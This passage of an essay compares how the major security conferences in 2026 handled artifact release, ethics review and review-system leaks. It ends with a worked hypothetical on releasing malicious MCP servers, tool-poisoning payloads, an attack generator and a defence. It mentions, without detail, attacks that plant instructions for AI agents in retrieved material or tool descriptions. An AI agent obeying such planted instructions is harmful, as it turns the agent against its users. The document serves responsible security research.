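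Badges also go out of date. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) reports on a study of 97 artifacts that had earned the top badge at two other security conferences. Researchers could install and run 43 of them within about an hour each. Three had stopped working only four months after their evaluation. Making an artifact public allows people other than its authors to try to repair it when it breaks.

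Many authors don't ask for the extra tests. In June 2026, secartifacts' *Results*, a list of badges for USENIX Security 2026, had about 150 artifacts, roughly two-thirds of which held only the "available" badge. One of these was the artifact for *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, which concerns instructions planted in material that AI systems retrieve. The tests are optional, so a missing badge doesn't mean that the code failed. At IEEE S&P, 37 of 56 available artifacts had the "reproduced" badge, according to secartifacts. That share is much higher, but sharing artifacts is optional there, so the authors who take part are probably better prepared.

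### Leaks from the review system

Confidential evaluation depends on keeping the files secret. In January 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in HotCRP, a website that conferences use to manage submissions and reviews, and downloaded papers and attachments from about 500 submissions to ACM CCS (Kohler, 2026, *Security notice 202601*). Kohler saw no evidence of bulk downloads from other conferences.

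Neither Kohler nor the program chairs of ACM CCS reported that attack code had leaked. But the conference tells authors to put links to their artifacts in the paper, so anyone with a stolen copy might have been able to follow them. Researchers who link to dangerous code should protect the link with a password and leave the password out of the paper.

Letting evaluators log in to a machine that the authors control is safer, because the code never has to leave it. USENIX Security allows this, but asks authors to include the private login key in their submission. If HotCRP leaked the submission, an attacker would get the key too. For code like the Toronto worm, researchers should arrange another way to send the key and cancel it after the evaluation.

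### What the ethics guidance asks

For 2026, USENIX also required a one-page ethics appendix. USENIX asked authors to identify everyone the research might affect, including companies, society and the researchers themselves. For each, they had to consider the effects of doing the research and of publishing it, now and in the future.

USENIX distinguishes tangible harms, such as losing money, from violations of rights, which count even if nobody suffers a tangible loss. Authors must say how they reduced each harm and which harms remain. They must then justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it.

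Authors can weigh harms against benefits or ask whether publication would violate anyone's rights. These approaches often agree, but they can conflict. A list of the scientists Li identified would help other researchers check Li's results, so weighing harms and benefits might favour sharing it with some of those researchers. Someone who puts the scientists' right to privacy first might refuse to share it at all. When the approaches conflict, USENIX wants authors to explain which one they followed and why. It also says that the right decision is sometimes not to publish.

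Authors can't justify releasing attack code just by pointing to an earlier paper that released similar code, because a decision that was acceptable in one case may be wrong in different circumstances. But they can cite earlier releases as evidence that their own adds little risk, as long as they explain how similar the code is.

USENIX doesn't treat approval from a university ethics board as enough, since it doesn't expect these boards to know computer security well. Authors must also name the vendors they warned and describe the outcome. If they haven't reported a vulnerability before submitting the paper, they need a convincing ethical reason for the delay.

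The guidance mostly treats publication as a single decision, while the reasons for withholding particular files go in the Open Science appendix. Researchers publishing an attack would do better to connect the two and explain the harm and benefit of releasing each sensitive component. One page leaves little room for this, so the less sensitive parts should get a sentence at most.

### How ethics committees decide

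*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) examines how the four leading conferences handle ethics. It draws on 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 researchers, half senior and half junior. Some had chaired a conference's program or its ethics committee.

IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up the first of these ethics committees in 2022. Interviewees attributed this partly to a 2021 IEEE S&P paper that involved deliberately sending flawed code to the Linux project without its consent. NDSS now has a committee too, while ACM CCS leaves ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks.

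A committee normally sees a paper only if a reviewer flags it. One or two members read it, question the authors through the review website and make a recommendation. The program chairs make the final decision, so the committee can't reject a paper itself. In a few cases, conferences have published a disputed paper with a public statement about its ethics on the first page.

The interviewees agreed that conferences need the power to reject unethical work, but they disagreed about much of the rest:

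- *Useful results from unethical research.* Most thought a conference should reject them. One junior researcher preferred publication, so that more people could work on a solution.
- *Statements on the first page.* Supporters thought they made the decision transparent. Critics said that they stigmatize the paper and that readers of a preprint never see them.
- *Compulsory ethics sections.* More than half said that writing one made them think about their research. But two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or using a language model to write it.
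- *Which papers to check.* Reviewers with a technical focus may miss an ethical problem, so one interviewee suggested that committees also examine a random sample.

Committees also disagree with each other. One interviewee knew of a paper that one of the four conferences rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted. The interviewees generally liked the idea of a single committee for all four, but doubted that it could find enough people or fit the conferences' different schedules.

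The biggest problem for attack code is that a committee sees the work after the experiment is over, and sometimes after the code is public, because USENIX Security lets authors post a preprint during review. Rejecting the paper doesn't remove the code. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult a committee earlier. At least four senior ones thought this would take too much work, and two said a previous advice service had closed because few people used it.

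The study's 20 interviews are too few to show how common any of these opinions are. One of its authors, Ben Stock, also co-chaired the program of USENIX Security 2026, according to USENIX, so he has a stake in the subject. The lead author, Florian Hantke, conducted the interviews.

USENIX Security introduced compulsory ethics sections in 2025 and turned away over 20% of papers in that year's first round, mainly because the section was missing. For 2027 it strongly encourages the section but no longer requires it. This may reduce copied text, but it also lets researchers leave the ethics analysis out of an attack paper unless a reviewer asks for it.

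### The other conferences

In 2026, IEEE S&P encouraged authors to share artifacts but did not require it. Its evaluators would test an exploit under embargo if the authors planned to release it later. They would not test proprietary artifacts that would never be public, and the conference expected authors to release everything it evaluated. This policy lets other researchers eventually check the artifacts that earn badges, but it means that code too dangerous to release gets no independent test.

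IEEE S&P also publishes a short review with every accepted paper, listing the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. Reviewers can use it to tell readers that the authors withheld code and whether the reason was convincing.

The ACM CCS 2026 *Call for Papers* was closer to the USENIX rules. Authors had to justify every missing artifact, and reviewers could reject a paper if they couldn't evaluate its main contribution. Acceptable reasons included the risk of releasing an attack too early. When authors couldn't share everything, ACM CCS encouraged them to provide partial, synthetic or redacted versions. Such versions suit malicious code with a separate payload better than they suit tool poisoning.

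NDSS's *Call for Artifacts* for 2026 made sharing voluntary and let authors have private code evaluated. But each experiment had to finish within a day and run on an ordinary desktop computer, unless the authors provided other equipment. The Toronto worm's runs lasted a week, so evaluators could have tested only a reduced version. That test might have confirmed that the worm copies itself, but not how far it spreads.

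| Conference in 2026 | Is sharing required? | Can evaluators test code that will never be public? |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Yes, unless reviewers accept a reason | Yes |
| IEEE S&P | No, but encouraged | No |
| ACM CCS | Expected where possible, with a reason for each omission | The call for papers doesn't say |
| NDSS | No, but encouraged | Yes |

For 2027, NDSS still only encourages authors to share their code. It expects them to report serious vulnerabilities or at least discuss how they plan to do so.

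Much research on attacking agents could also be submitted to machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has authors complete a checklist, and several of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees wanted security conferences to adopt something similar for ethics. A checklist makes it harder to forget a topic, but reviewers can't tell from a yes-or-no answer whether a reason for withholding code is good. The *Call for Artifacts* for ACM CAIS, a new conference on AI systems, encourages authors to have the artifacts of accepted papers evaluated and offers the same three badges as the security conferences. Machine-learning conferences have had leaks too. In November 2025, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview, its review website, had exposed the identities of authors and reviewers.

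USENIX Security and ACM CCS ask researchers who submit papers on attacking AI to explain how practical and general the attack is. This discourages unrealistic attacks, but it also rewards researchers for building attacks that work on many models, and those attacks have the most potential for misuse.

### A malicious-server paper under the USENIX rules

Suppose a team submitted a paper on eight malicious MCP servers to USENIX Security 2026. Seven used known kinds of attack, including tool poisoning. The eighth exploited an unpatched flaw in one host, and the team had reported the flaw to the host's maker. The team also wrote a program that generates new servers, kept logs of all its trials and built a defence that checks tool descriptions.

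| Component | What the rules decide | What reviewers must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Public by default | Whether any of the seven known attacks is too sensitive |
| Payloads | A zero-day exploit may qualify for an exception | Whether this one does, and for how long |
| Generator | The team must list it and share it or give a reason | Whether mass production adds enough risk to restrict it |
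| Logs | Public, apart from sensitive entries | Which entries are sensitive |
| Prompts | Public, unless there is a valid reason such as a license | Whether the reason is valid |
| Defence | Public by default | Whether it contains any sensitive attack material |

The team can't withhold all eight servers just because they are malicious, since every attack paper could use that argument. For the seven known attacks, it would have to show that its versions add significant risk beyond what is already public, which would be difficult now that Huang and colleagues' 114 servers are available. The public copies should include the exact tool descriptions.

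If the team makes the payloads in the seven servers harmless, it should explain this at submission, because the committee later compares the public copy with what reviewers received. The team could restrict access to the exploit for the unpatched flaw. USENIX doesn't say what happens to the exploit after a patch comes out. But its ban on restricting harmless material also applies after the evaluation, so a reviewer could reasonably expect the team to make the exploit public once users have had time to install the patch. The team could commit to this in the Open Science appendix.

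How to release the generator is the hardest decision. If it is one of the paper's main contributions, the committee will check that it is available, and USENIX has no specific exception for programs that produce attacks. As with Zhao and colleagues' generator, the team could publish the program with harmless sample parts and restrict the malicious ones. The evaluators could test the complete version in confidence. Reviewers might still ask for a full public release if the malicious parts closely resemble ones that anyone can already download.

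The team should publish the logs so that others can check its success rates. It may have to remove login details, personal information and any text that reveals how to exploit the unpatched flaw. Restricting all the logs because a few entries are sensitive would break the rules.

The team should publish the user tasks and its own system prompts. A company's system prompt may be subject to a license, which USENIX accepts as a reason for withholding it. If the team withholds a prompt for this reason, it should name the exact version and publish a hash of the text.

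The team has no obvious reason to withhold the defence, and developers could start using it immediately. The team should also publish the harmless servers it used to measure false alarms. If the defence contains examples of the unpatched attack, the team can remove them from the public version and give the evaluators the complete one.

If the evaluators then awarded the "reproduced" badge, readers could re-run the seven known attacks themselves. They would have to rely on the evaluators' result for the eighth attack until the host's maker fixed the flaw and the team released the exploit, unless the team approved their access request sooner.
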